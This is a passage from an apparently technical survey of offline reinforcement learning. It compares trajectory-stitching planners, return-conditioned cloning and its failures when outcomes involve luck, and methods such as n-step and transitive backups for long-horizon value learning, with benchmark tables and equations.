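When several people supplied the data, the method learns an average of their separate successor representations, not the successor representation of the pooled policy. The pooled policy's table would connect A with E, but no average of the separate tables does. The connection can arise only if the network, in fitting all the tables with one set of representations, places both A and E close to B. Contrastive methods work against this because they push apart the representations of states drawn at random, and states from different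 trajectories are paired only in these random draws.

On eight OGBench datasets, mostly mazes with short training trajectories, success averaged 35% with BYOL-γ and 26% with plain cloning. A version that bootstraps the successor representation averaged 32%, and a contrastive one 27%. Long-range prediction was key, since predicting only the next state cut the average on seven of the datasets from 33% to 24%. The gain was small with camera images (37% against 34%), and no method reached the most distant goals in a giant maze. The weight of the additional loss needed tuning for each environment.

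The method does not favour any action because of its outcome, so it adds no optimality. At A, the representation of E should resemble that of B, but at B the policy must still distinguish E from C, which the cloning loss helps it do.

### Long plans from short segments

Planners join trajectories at test time. CompDiffuser, the method of Luo and colleagues, trains one diffusion model on short segments and then generates several overlapping segments together. The model treats the probability of a long plan from start $q_s$ to goal $q_g$ as

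$$p(\tau\mid q_s,q_g)\propto p(\tau_1\mid q_s,\tau_2)\;\prod_{k=2}^{K-1}p(\tau_k\mid\tau_{k-1},\tau_{k+1})\;p(\tau_K\mid\tau_{K-1},q_g),$$

so each segment depends only on its neighbours. All segments start as noise. At every denoising step, the model adjusts each one to fit the current, still noisy, versions of the segments beside it. Information about the start and the goal thus spreads inwards from both ends, and a separate network turns the finished plan into actions.

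These are success rates in percent after training on trajectories of at most four maze cells. The BYOL-γ figures come from Lawson and colleagues and the rest from Luo and colleagues:

| Maze | Plain cloning | Cloning with BYOL-γ | Hierarchical implicit Q-learning | CompDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 45 | 58 | 94 | 96 |
| Ant, large | 3 | 19 | 67 | 86 |
| Ant, giant | 0 | – | 21 | 65 |
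| Humanoid, large | 6 | 13 | 31 | 72 |
| Humanoid, giant | 0 | – | 12 | 67 |

The advantage grows with trip length, which can reach 30 cells. CompDiffuser also worked with data from an ant that wandered almost at random, scoring 81% in the medium maze, compared with 37% for the hierarchical method.

Some of this success comes from planning only the ant's two floor coordinates. When the plan also included its joint positions and velocities, success fell from 86% to 66% in the large maze, level with the hierarchical method, and from 65% to 28% in the giant one. Success in the giant maze also fell, to 27%, when CompDiffuser didn't make a new plan whenever the ant strayed.

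The planner searches for a plausible route, which need not be the shortest. The user sets the number of segments, which determines the plan's approximate length, and this setting is the only way to favour short routes. If there are too many segments, the plan wanders back and forth to use them up.

### What happens at the joins

In *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning*, Sun, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in how such planners combine segments. Their toy problem has two valid plans, one that stays at +1 and one that stays at −1. Each short segment is valid at either level, but all the segments in a plan must be at the same level. CompDiffuser's 4-step plans usually stayed at one level, but its 12-step plans often jumped between the two.

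The planner settles disagreements in the overlaps by averaging the two predictions or letting one overwrite the other. Its prediction for the inside of a segment depends on the states at the segment's ends, but a poor fit inside doesn't move the ends. Sun and colleagues instead define a single energy for the whole plan. Leaving out weights for the overlaps, it is

$$E(x)=\sum_k\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\big\|x_k-\mu_k(b_k)\big\|^2,$$

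where $x_k$ are the states in segment $k$, $b_k$ are the states at its ends, $\mu_k$ is the model's prediction given those ends, and $\sigma$ is the noise level.

A simple example has one inner state $x$, one end state $b$, the prediction $\mu(b)=b$ and $\sigma=1$. The energy is $\tfrac12(x-b)^2$, and gradient descent on it changes $x$ by $b-x$ and $b$ by $x-b$. The older planner makes only the first change. If both updates came from one energy, the effect of $b$ on the update of $x$ would equal the effect of $x$ on the update of $b$. Both effects are 1 under gradient descent, but they are 1 and 0 under the older rule, so its updates aren't gradient ascent on any probability distribution over whole plans.

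Adding the missing reaction at the ends raised the planner's success rate from 77% to 84% for a point in the giant maze and from 72% to 82% for an ant. An approximation limited the extra computation, so planning for the ant took 25 seconds per attempt instead of 17. Another method, which repeatedly resamples the joins, also reached 82% but took 168 seconds. The ant results varied widely between the three runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Scores also differ between papers. In the giant humanoid maze, the repaired planner reached 49%, whereas Luo and colleagues had reported 67% for the original.

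The energy measures whether the segments fit together and contains no reward term, so the repair makes plans more coherent without making the planner more likely to choose higher-reward ones.

### Bringing values back

Other researchers keep the cloning loss but use a value to set what the policy should aim for. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose the mildest version, R²CSL, in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*. It sets the requested return in every state to the highest return that any recorded trajectory earned from there, rather than subtracting each reward from the initial request. They prove that, with unlimited data, this does at least as well as any request that follows the usual subtraction rule.

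If the map had no road to F, the only return recorded at A would be 0. An ordinary request would stay at 0 and lead through B to C. R²CSL would request 0 at A, which leads to B, and then 1 at B, which leads to E. But R²CSL takes the maximum only over recorded returns, so with the road to F restored, it requests 0.6 at A, which leads to F.

Liu and colleagues prefer quantile regression to the expectiles of implicit Q-learning for learning the highest recorded return. An upper expectile can be a return that no trajectory earned, whereas a quantile can match the highest return exactly if enough trajectories earned it. In a small maze where 10% of trajectories reached the goal, a quantile level of 0.95 produced stitching but 0.85 did not. When only 1% reached the goal, stitching required a level of 0.99. As in the map without F, every recorded trajectory from the start moved in the same direction.

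On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, R²CSL averaged 67, while RvS with one fixed rule for the target averaged at most 58. Most of that gain seems to come from choosing the target automatically, since RvS averages 65 if one picks the best of the three tested targets for each dataset afterwards. In the medium ant mazes, R²CSL scored below 1 out of 100. The paper also proves that a version that looks enough steps ahead finds the best policy within the data. On the map, one step is enough. Adding the reward for the road to B to the best return recorded at B gives 1, and this calculation is a backup.

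Lei and colleagues replace the recorded return with an estimated probability of reaching the goal. A generative model learns which states followed each action, without bootstrapping. Expectile regression then estimates the highest such probability among the recorded actions, and the policy receives this value along with the state and the goal. The regression reintroduces a maximum over actions, but the values being maximised are those of the demonstrators' policy, so the method amounts to one step of policy improvement.

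It isn't obvious that this should join trajectories. Their example has the same structure as the map without F, and they put the chance of reaching E by way of B at 1/2, which is correct for the pooled policy. But no single training trajectory goes from A to E, so a model trained on states from the same trajectory would, with exact learning, estimate the chance as 0. Any success on such trips has to come from generalisation. The method did outperform temporal augmentation on Ghugare and colleagues' ball mazes. On six D4RL ant mazes its scores totalled 316, compared with 126 for Decision Transformer and 432 for implicit Q-learning, although most of those tests do not require a new combination of start and goal.

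Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called QCS. It first trains a Q-function by implicit Q-learning, which brings back both bootstrapping and an approximate maximum. It then adds a term to the return-conditioned cloning loss that favours actions with high Q-values. This term is weighted more heavily on trajectories with low returns.

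A comparison on D4RL explains the weighting. One policy was Decision Transformer, and the other simply took the action with the highest learned Q-value:

| Data | Decision Transformer | Highest Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, expert | 91 | −4 |
| Cheetah, mixed | 37 | 53 |
| Hopper, expert | 110 | 2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 83 | 92 |
| Walker, expert | 109 | 0 |
| Walker, mixed | 67 | 91 |

Experts take nearly the same action each time, with nearly the same value, so the network learns that value for every action, and which action it rates highest becomes arbitrary. Kim and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated car whose true Q-values they could calculate. When they trained the network directly on those values, expert data still produced an almost flat estimate across actions, while more varied data produced an accurate one. Bootstrapping therefore can't be the only cause. The comparison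 puts value-based learning at a disadvantage, since practical methods restrain the maximum to avoid this problem. QCS does so with the cloning loss, and Kim and colleagues report that it often exceeded the best return in the locomotion data and clearly beat earlier methods in the large ant mazes.

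## Lucky outcomes, rare outcomes and requests beyond the data

Outcome-conditioned cloning treats each recorded action as a correct example of how to get the outcome that followed. This is safe on the route map, because the road from B to E always gives a reward of 1. But in a card game a bad bet sometimes wins, and the record of that win then counts as evidence for the bet. A value-based learner averages over all the outcomes that followed an action, while a learner that conditions on one outcome uses only the records in which that outcome occurred.

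### When a policy earns what the user requests

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when this is harmless. Let $f(s)$ be the return that the user requests in state $s$, and let $\pi_f$ be the policy that return conditioning learns from unlimited data. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem has three assumptions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy earns the requested return with probability at least $\alpha_f$.
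- **Near-determinism.** Each action in each state has one usual reward and next state, and something else happens with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- **Consistency.** The request falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

The gap between the average request and the average return then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_1}[f(s_1)]-J(\pi_f)\le\epsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+2\Big)H^2.$$

The factor $H^2$ appears because a chance event can happen at any of the $H$ steps and can reduce the total reward by up to $H$ points. The term $1/\alpha_f$ appears because lucky trajectories can make up a larger share of the examples when the requested return is rare. In a 10-step task with $\epsilon=0.001$, the gap is at most 1.2 points out of 10 if 10% of trajectories meet the request. If only 1% meet it, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the gap can't exceed 10.

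If the environment is deterministic, the gap is zero and the policy earns exactly the return the user requests. The policy is then optimal if the user requests the best possible return and the data contain that return from every starting state. By contrast, the guarantee for pessimistic value-based learning doesn't require near-determinism or a user who knows which return to request.

### Two gambles

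Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.9, while a risky action gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The demonstrators choose each action half the time, so their average return is 0.5. Only the risky action ever gives 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always takes it and gets an average return of 0.1. More data would not change this, because every trajectory with a return of 1 uses the risky action. The result is consistent with the theorem because, with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\alpha_f=0.05$, the bound is 2.2, which is larger than the maximum possible return of 1.

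Requesting a return of 0.9 would solve the problem, but the user would have to know that 0.9 is the best average available. The improvement theorem for success conditioning does not apply here, because it requires an event that is at least as likely after better actions, and the safe action never returns exactly 1. One remedy is to label each record a success with probability equal to its return, a conversion that Russo's result covers. The safe action then accounts for 90% of the successes, and a policy cloned from them has an average return of 0.82.

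Now suppose that every game ends in a win worth 1 or a loss worth 0. The demonstrators take one action in 10% of games and win 90% of those games. In the rest, they take a second action and win 10% of the time. They win $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1=18\%$ of their games overall, and half of those wins come from each action. A policy conditioned on winning therefore chooses each action half the time and wins 50% of its games, whereas always choosing the first action would win 90%.

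Conditioning helps here because it multiplies each action's frequency by its chance of winning, but it falls short of the optimum because the frequency still affects the choice. The good action is nine times as likely to win, but the demonstrators chose it a ninth as often, so the conditioned policy chooses the two actions equally often. The user can't fix this with a different request, because the only other recorded return is 0. A value-based learner compares the actions' chances of winning, 0.9 and 0.1, and always picks the better action if it has enough records of the rare one to estimate its value.

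*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) ran this game with 1,000 recorded choices and varied how rarely the demonstrators took the good action. Neither return conditioning nor plain cloning of the winning records ever favoured one action over the other.

Randomness doesn't always do this much damage. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) simulated a shop that sells 30 perishable items over 20 periods with random demand. The learners trained on 500 recorded episodes from a sensible pricing policy. The plain return-conditioned network, RvS, earned 97.0% of the optimal return, plain cloning 96.8%, Decision Transformer 96.3% and conservative Q-learning 92.6%. Q-learning without pessimism earned 24.7%. Luck probably matters less here because it is spread over 20 periods, so the total depends little on any one lucky sale.

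When the recorded prices were almost random, however, both return-conditioned methods fell to about 86%. Plain cloning, which does not request a return, stayed above 95% because it could still recover the most common price in each state.

### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Among the records in which the long shot paid 1, gambling always pays. No policy could produce that set of records in the real game. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, turn this observation into a condition. With unlimited data, they prove, a policy reliably achieves a requested outcome $z$ that occurs in the data if and only if

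$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},z)=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

Knowing the outcome must not help predict how the environment will respond to the actions. Returns and final states usually violate this condition when chance affects them.

Their method, ESPER, replaces the return with a label that meets the condition. A network learns to sort trajectories into clusters that help to predict the demonstrator's actions but don't help a second network to predict the next state. ESPER then computes the average return of each cluster and clones the actions with that average as an input. In both gambles, the ideal clusters correspond to the two actions and have averages of 0.9 and 0.1, so a request for 0.9 selects the better action every time.

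Paster and colleagues tested this on three games. In the simplest, the player can take a sure 1 or choose between two bets that lose money on average. In Connect Four, the opponent has a 20% chance of leaving the rightmost column unblocked, and some of the data came from a policy that always played there. The third is a shortened version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048. The best possible average in each game is 1:

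| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives a much lower Connect Four score for Decision Transformer, no more than 0.2. In 2048, return conditioning did no better with 5 million recorded frames than with a twentieth of them. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual robot and Atari benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem. Decision Transformer's good scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on tasks such as driving or conversation, where much depends on what others do.

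ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings. Yang and colleagues add that it doesn't account for randomness in the rewards. It can also merge two very different behaviours that have the same average return, and a policy that mixes them may do neither well.

Their alternative conditions on a learned summary $z$ of the trajectory's future. Training requires that $z$ carry no information about rewards or next states beyond what the past and the current action already provide:

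$$I(r_t;z\mid\tau_{<t},s_t,a_t)=0,\qquad I(s_{t+1};z\mid\tau_{<t},s_t,a_t)=0,$$

where $\tau_{<t}$ is the trajectory before step $t$. The summary may still reveal what the demonstrator was going to do. A separate network $V(z)$ learns the average return that goes with each summary. At test time, the algorithm samples many summaries and uses the one with the highest $V(z)$. If training succeeds exactly, $V(z)$ equals the return that the policy will really earn on average.

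In the game with the rare good action, this method came close to the best possible result at every level of rarity. On an icy grid where the agent often slips sideways, it did about as well as Decision Transformer when the data were good. When the data were poor, it still performed reasonably, while Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain cloning.

Choosing the summary with the highest $V(z)$ maximises over estimated values, so correcting for luck this way brings back part of the optimisation. The method maximises over whole recorded behaviours rather than single actions, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it still doesn't stitch together parts of different trajectories.

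### Rare returns without any luck

Return conditioning can also fail in a deterministic task, because good returns may be too rare to learn from. Examples become much scarcer as the requested return rises. In the 20-step task used earlier to explain backups, where demonstrators choose correctly half the time, about 1.5% of trajectories contain exactly 15 right actions and one in 5,500 contains exactly 18.

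Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a case in which moderate requests also lead to the wrong choice. The first action leads into one of two corridors. In the better corridor, each right action earns 1, but the demonstrators take it only 10% of the time. In the worse one, each right action earns 0.5, and they take it 50% of the time. After a wrong action in either corridor, the agent earns nothing more.

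The chance of a total of $k$ is roughly proportional to $0.1^k$ in the better corridor and to $0.25^k$ in the worse one, where a total of $k$ takes $2k$ right actions. A trajectory that earned 3 points was therefore probably in the worse corridor, so a request for 3 leads there. Only a total above $H/2$ proves that a trajectory took the better corridor, and the demonstrators reach such a total at most once in about $10^{H/2}$ attempts, or one in ten billion with 20 steps. Backups avoid the problem because the situation in each corridor is the same at every step, so a few records of each transition are enough to show that the better corridor gives twice as much reward per right action.

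The same rarity enters the bound for finite data. Apart from constants and a fitting error, the loss from having only $N$ records is at most

$$\frac{C_f}{\alpha_f}\,H^2\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $C_f$ limits how much more often the new policy visits a state than the data do. Halving this term takes 16 times as much data. That is better than the 32 times for the version of pessimistic value learning that can actually run, but $1/\alpha_f$ can grow exponentially with task length even when the data cover every state and action well.

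Cloning only the best fraction of trajectories has almost the same guarantees and weaknesses as return conditioning. In the long-shot game, it copies the lucky gamblers. The main difference is that it uses only a small part of the data, whereas return conditioning may also learn from the poor trajectories.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the effect of coverage with a point moving on a plane. The data were 100 random walks that drifted towards the top right, and the goal lay in the centre. When the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, the return-conditioned methods did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning. When there was a reward only at the goal, they did poorly. In the hardest version, a ring of penalties surrounded the goal. Even the random walks that reached the goal usually spent enough time in the ring to make their returns negative. Neither return-conditioned method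 learned to achieve a positive return.

Value-based methods performed best on most of the D4RL datasets tested. The main exception was a pen-handling task for a simulated robot hand, with only 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations. On this task, Decision Transformer, a return-conditioned method, beat implicit Q-learning, and a simpler value-based method was unstable. With 5,000 expert trajectories for the same task, the value-based methods performed well again. Return conditioning is therefore useful in practice when the data are few and already good.

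### Giving rare returns more weight

One response is to train the network more often on the best trajectories in the data. *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning via Data Rebalancing* (2022) samples each recorded step with a probability proportional to the normalised return of its trajectory. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rebalancing Return Coverage for Conditional Sequence Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to Decision Transformer. They add a penalty that pulls the policy towards expert behaviour on the expert trajectories, and prove that for a common type of policy this amounts to giving those trajectories extra weight. Their full method also favours actions with high learned Q-values.

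Rebalancing and Q-values each raised Decision Transformer's average score across three locomotion datasets. Bai and colleagues report 100.6 for Decision Transformer alone, 104.0 with rebalancing, 104.1 with Q-values and 109.1 with both. In D4RL's medium and large ant mazes, however, the full method scored only 30 and 10, compared with 70 and 47.5 for implicit Q-learning. Rebalancing can't add good trajectories that are missing from the data.

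Rebalancing also cannot remove the effect of luck. Suppose the weights depend only on a trajectory's total return and the network conditions on that same total. All records with the same total then get the same weight, which cancels when the network estimates how often each action led to that total. Even with unlimited data, requesting a return of 1 in the long-shot game would still lead to gambling. Rebalancing does help the network fit rare requests from limited data, but Bai and colleagues' theory of it still assumes near-determinism.

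### When one label per trajectory is enough

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that, despite these failures, a learner often doesn't need a reward for every step. In the paper's main setting, each trajectory has a single score that on average equals the sum of its hidden rewards. The method fits a reward to each state and action so that the sums match the recorded scores, and trains a pessimistic value function on those rewards rather than conditioning on the score.

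Under realizability and Bellman completeness, the method needs about $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal policy, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $C$ again measures coverage. No method can improve on the dependence on $H$ and $\varepsilon$ in general. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so having only a single score per trajectory increases the number of trajectories needed by about a factor of $H$. Comparisons between pairs of trajectories work nearly as well as scores.

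In the 20-step task, each right action raises the score by one point, so a regression on ordinary scores can find the right action at every step without a single perfect trajectory. Asking for a perfect score requires exponentially many trajectories because it conditions on the total, not because only the total is recorded.

The conclusion changes if the label records only whether every step was right, as it might for a mathematical proof with no room for error. Ren and Xie prove that the expected shortfall of any offline learner, value-based or not, can then be at least

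$$\tfrac14\big(1-n\,2^{1-H}\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories and certain success is worth 1. With 20 steps and 100,000 trajectories, this is still 0.20. Nearly every trajectory in their example fails, and a failure doesn't reveal which step was wrong. Demonstrators who were right 95% of the time at each step would complete 36% of 20-step attempts, so the result is a warning about data in which success is very rare.

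Between these extremes, the difficulty depends on how much the final outcome changes when the reward for one step changes. Ren and Xie identify a class of objectives for which the amount of data needed grows only polynomially, but their method requires that the rule combining the steps into the outcome be known.

### Requests above the best recorded return

The theorem covers only requests that the demonstrators sometimes met. Liu and colleagues point out that in a deterministic task, a network given a consistent request of this kind can never earn more than the best trajectory the demonstrators could have produced. To do better, the user has to break one of the assumptions, most directly by asking for more than any demonstrator earned. Rawat notes that the training objective doesn't constrain what the network then does. Since the earliest work on these methods, researchers have hoped that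 the network will extend the trend in its training data.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on the moving point, with a wall that limited the routes to the goal. Some recorded trips went up from the test's starting position, and others went from the left to the goal. No trip from the starting position had earned anything, so a request for a high return there was new to the network. The plain RvS network did almost as well as the value-based methods. But when the researchers added trips that went right from the starting position, it no longer did better than cloning the best trajectories. Before that, it had apparently copied the recorded trips regardless of the requested return, until it reached a place where the data included a route to the goal. Decision Transformer failed even without the extra trips. It also takes earlier steps as input, and every recorded trip with that history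 had continued upwards.

Requesting a higher return may change a network's behaviour very little, even when the data support the request. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) reports that, on one dataset for a simulated ant, Decision Transformer's first attention layer gave very little weight to the requested returns. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the same weakness as common in models of this type.

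One way to handle unfamiliar requests is to check the network's answer. *Double Check My Desired Return* (2025) generates actions for a range of returns, estimates the value of each action with temporal-difference learning, and takes the action whose estimate is closest to the return actually requested. This helps only if the value estimates extrapolate better than the policy, and both are learned from the same data.

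*Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) avoids such requests by predicting the highest return that the data support in each state and requesting it. Liu and colleagues' R²CSL does the same. In a random environment, though, the highest recorded return is also the one most likely to be partly due to luck. In the long-shot game, the highest recorded return is 1, and requesting it earns 0.1, whereas an ordinary request for 0.9 earns 0.9. The guarantee that R²CSL does at least as well as ordinary requests therefore can't hold in games like this one.

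Value-based methods have no guarantee beyond the data either. Rawat illustrates this with an operator who can keep or replace an engine with low or high mileage. The log holds 40 records of each combination except replacing a high-mileage engine, for which it has none. Replacing is the best choice at high mileage, with a true value of 4.31, but ordinary Q-learning with a fitted value table estimated its value at 0 and conservative Q-learning at −2.78. These estimates come from the regularisation and the pessimism penalty, not from evidence. Both learners would therefore always keep a high-mileage engine, which is worth about 2.0, less than half the value of replacing it.

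A pessimistic learner is still guaranteed to perform comparably to any policy that the data cover. A user who requests a return that isn't in the data has no such guarantee, and can't tell from the training loss whether the network's output will follow the trend or be unaffected by the request.

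## Long tasks and the accumulation of error in learned values

Backups let a value-based learner average over luck and combine rare pieces of good behaviour, but they become less reliable as tasks get longer. On the route map, the value of E reached B on the first pass and A on the second. If A were 1,000 stops from E, the value of E would take 1,000 passes to reach A, and each pass would train the network on the previous pass's estimates.

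Suppose the learner estimates the number of steps to a goal, knows the last step exactly, and adds an error of up to $\epsilon$ with every fit. The error $e_T$ at a distance of $T$ steps then satisfies

$$e_T\le\epsilon+e_{T-1}\le(T-1)\,\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon=0.05$, the estimate for a goal 1,000 steps away can be wrong by about 50 steps. Independent errors would partly cancel, but taking a maximum favours overestimates, so the errors tend to have the same sign. Discounting also shrinks the differences in value between actions. With $\gamma=0.999$, a goal 3,000 steps away has a value of about 0.05, and one extra step lowers it by only 0.00005. The network has to resolve differences this small to choose the right action.

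Cloning and Monte Carlo estimates have no such chain, because their labels come straight from the log.

### A thousand times more data

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether enough data would overcome the problem. The researchers generated up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. In one, a humanoid crosses a giant maze. In the others, a robot arm arranges eight cubes or solves a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons. The data came from scripts that made competent movements with no overall purpose, such as moving a random cube to a random place. To isolate the difficulty of long tasks, the researchers supplied exact positions instead of camera images and removed test goals that might require unfamiliar states.

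These are success rates in percent, with a billion transitions for the arm and 100 million for the maze:

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned cloning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 0 | 19 | 12 | 17 |
| Q-learning with a cloning penalty | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| Contrastive RL (Monte Carlo) | 0 | 19 | 12 | 76 |
| Cloning penalty, longer backups | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
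| Hierarchical cloning | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| SHARSA | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |

More data hardly helped the methods with one-step backups. On the 20-button puzzle, Q-learning with a cloning penalty scored 17% with a million transitions and 16% with a billion, and it solved only one of the five test arrangements in both cases. The same methods did well on data from the same scripts with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the data weren't the obstacle. Using a network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, improved performance on some tasks but didn't lead to mastery of any. Plain cloning did even worse, so these results aren't a reason to abandon learned values altogether.

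The researchers measured the error directly in a simpler task, a "combination lock", where one of two actions in each state moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary one-step Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before it relies on an estimate. Both versions fitted their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step values were much further from the true ones, and their errors grew with distance from the goal. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that the values are accurate. Larger networks and lower learning rates did little to reduce these errors.

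### Longer backups and subgoals

The 64-step version is an example of an $n$-step backup, whose target is

$$y=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{h+i}+\gamma^n\max_a Q(s_{h+n},a).$$

With 64-step backups ($n=64$), a lock with 4,096 states needs about 64 backups in a row instead of 4,096. In the robot tasks, backups of 25 or 50 steps greatly improved the results on the puzzles and in the maze, with the same network size.

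In return, the learner must accept whatever the demonstrator did during those $n$ steps. In the lock experiment, each recorded segment for the 64-step learner was either right throughout or wrong throughout. A demonstrator who was right on 99% of steps would make at least one mistake in almost half of 64-step segments. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within short segments. Their scripted demonstrations largely met this assumption, but hesitant human demonstrations may not.

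Longer backups didn't help at all with the eight cubes, whereas hierarchical cloning, which learns no values, succeeded 27% of the time, so error in the values can't be the whole explanation. A policy for a distant goal also has to represent a complicated relation between the goal and the next movement, and choosing a nearby subgoal first simplifies that relation.

SHARSA, the researchers' own method, combines subgoals with longer backups. One cloned policy proposes 32 subgoals, a value function picks the best, and a second cloned policy moves towards it. The value function uses bootstrapping to evaluate the recorded behaviour, so picking the best subgoal is a single step of policy improvement. Replacing these values with implicit Q-learning's approximately optimal ones did not improve the results. SHARSA was the only method in the table to score above 20% on every task, but more data sometimes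 made it worse. On the eight-cube task, its score fell from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with a billion.

### A different optimality condition

An $n$-step backup shortens the chain only by a fixed factor. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, use a condition that can shorten it much more. They consider tasks in which the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching a goal $g$ and actions have deterministic effects. If the shortest route from $s$ takes $d^*(s,g)$ steps, discounting makes the optimal value

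$$V^*(s,g)=\gamma^{d^*(s,g)}.$$

A route through a waypoint $w$ can't be shorter than the shortest route, so $d^*(s,g)\le d^*(s,w)+d^*(w,g)$. This is the triangle inequality. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, a longer distance means a smaller value, and the inequality becomes

$$V^*(s,g)\ge V^*(s,w)\,V^*(w,g).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the value of reaching a waypoint 40 steps away is 0.669, and the value of reaching a goal 60 steps beyond it, measured from the waypoint, is 0.547. Their product is 0.366, the value of a 100-step route. If the waypoint lies on a shortest route, this is the true value of reaching the goal from the start. If there is also an 80-step route that avoids the waypoint, the true value is 0.448.

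The learner can therefore set $V(s,g)$ to the largest product over all waypoints. This is still an explicit optimality objective, but it maximises over waypoints instead of actions. If the learner starts with correct values for goals one step away, the first pass gives correct values up to 2 steps away, the next up to 4, and the next up to 8. Ten passes cover 1,024 steps, whereas one-step backups need about 1,000 passes. The number of passes grows with $\log T$ if the waypoints fall near the middle.

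Every join adds the errors of both halves, so fewer passes do not by themselves guarantee a smaller error. Building a 1,024-step estimate from single steps takes 1,023 joins, so the worst-case error is $1{,}023\,\epsilon$, the same as in the one-step chain. Fewer passes still help because correct information reaches distant goals sooner, so a smaller share of training uses targets that are still wrong.

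### Building the inequality into the network

Quasimetric learning builds the inequality into the network itself. One simple distance that always satisfies it is

$$d(s,g)=\max_i\,\max\big(0,\;f_i(g)-f_i(s)\big),$$

where the $f_i$ are learned functions. The change in any $f_i$ from $s$ to $g$ is the change from $s$ to $w$ plus the change from $w$ to $g$, so the direct distance can never exceed the sum of the two parts.

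The guarantee makes the distances consistent with each other, but not necessarily correct. A network that gives every pair a distance of 0 also satisfies the inequality, so the learner still needs data to determine the scale and shape of the distances. In the tests for *Transitive RL*, QRL, a quasimetric method from 2023, succeeded in only 3% of attempts in the humanoid maze and never solved either large puzzle. Earlier sections described a similar split, with better generalisation to distant goals in some navigation tasks but worse results in the box-moving grid.

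### Transitive RL

Transitive RL (TRL), published in October 2025, uses the inequality as a backup instead. Taking the maximum over every possible waypoint tends to overestimate values. Two earlier methods that searched more widely for waypoints scored between 0% and 2% on the long tasks. TRL considers only waypoints between the state and the goal on the same recorded trajectory, and it replaces the hard maximum with the expectile loss from implicit Q-learning. For each recorded segment, it picks a random waypoint, multiplies the value of getting from the start to the waypoint by the value of getting from the waypoint to the end, and trains the value of the whole segment towards that product.

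Random waypoints rarely fall exactly in the middle of a segment, but Park and colleagues prove that the expected recursion depth is at most $\log T/\log(4/3)$ for a segment of $T$ steps, or about 24 when $T = 1{,}000$.

On the 20-button puzzle with a billion transitions, TRL succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 47% for a Monte Carlo estimate and 19% for one-step backups. On the 24-button puzzle the rates were 51%, 37% and 13%. But in the humanoid maze, TRL and the Monte Carlo estimate both scored 79%, and one-step backups scored 3%. The maze result is good evidence against long chains of backups, but it does not show that joining segments is better than reading distances from the log. TRL only matched $n$-step backups whose $n$ was tuned for each task, so its advantage over them is that nobody has to choose $n$.

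### DCRL and the limits of recursion within a trajectory

TRL picks segments of all lengths in random order, so it may train the value of a long segment before the values of its parts are accurate. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, September 2026) addresses this with DCRL, which splits a segment at its midpoint, keeps halving the pieces until only single steps remain, and then trains the values from the shortest pieces upwards. The loss is not biased towards higher values, so this part of the method takes no maximum.

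As a result, this part learns only how long the recorded route took. Suppose a trajectory takes 100 steps from $s$ to $g$, although a 60-step route exists elsewhere in the data. Splitting the trajectory in half gives two 50-step segments, which add up to 100 again. Each segment might be the shortest route between its own ends. The learner can detect the detour only by comparing the whole trajectory with a route from another one, and no choice of waypoint within the trajectory makes that comparison.

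DCRL therefore adds a second loss that uses goals from the whole dataset. This loss pulls the value of a state towards $\gamma^n$ times the value $n$ steps later on the trajectory, and gives higher targets more weight. This is an $n$-step backup with an approximate maximum, so DCRL still relies on conventional backups to improve on the recorded routes. The recursion gives those backups reliable long-distance values to start from.

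Jeon and Lee report these success rates in percent, with 100 million transitions for the four cubes and a billion for the other tasks:

| Method | Humanoid maze | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Four cubes | Eight cubes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
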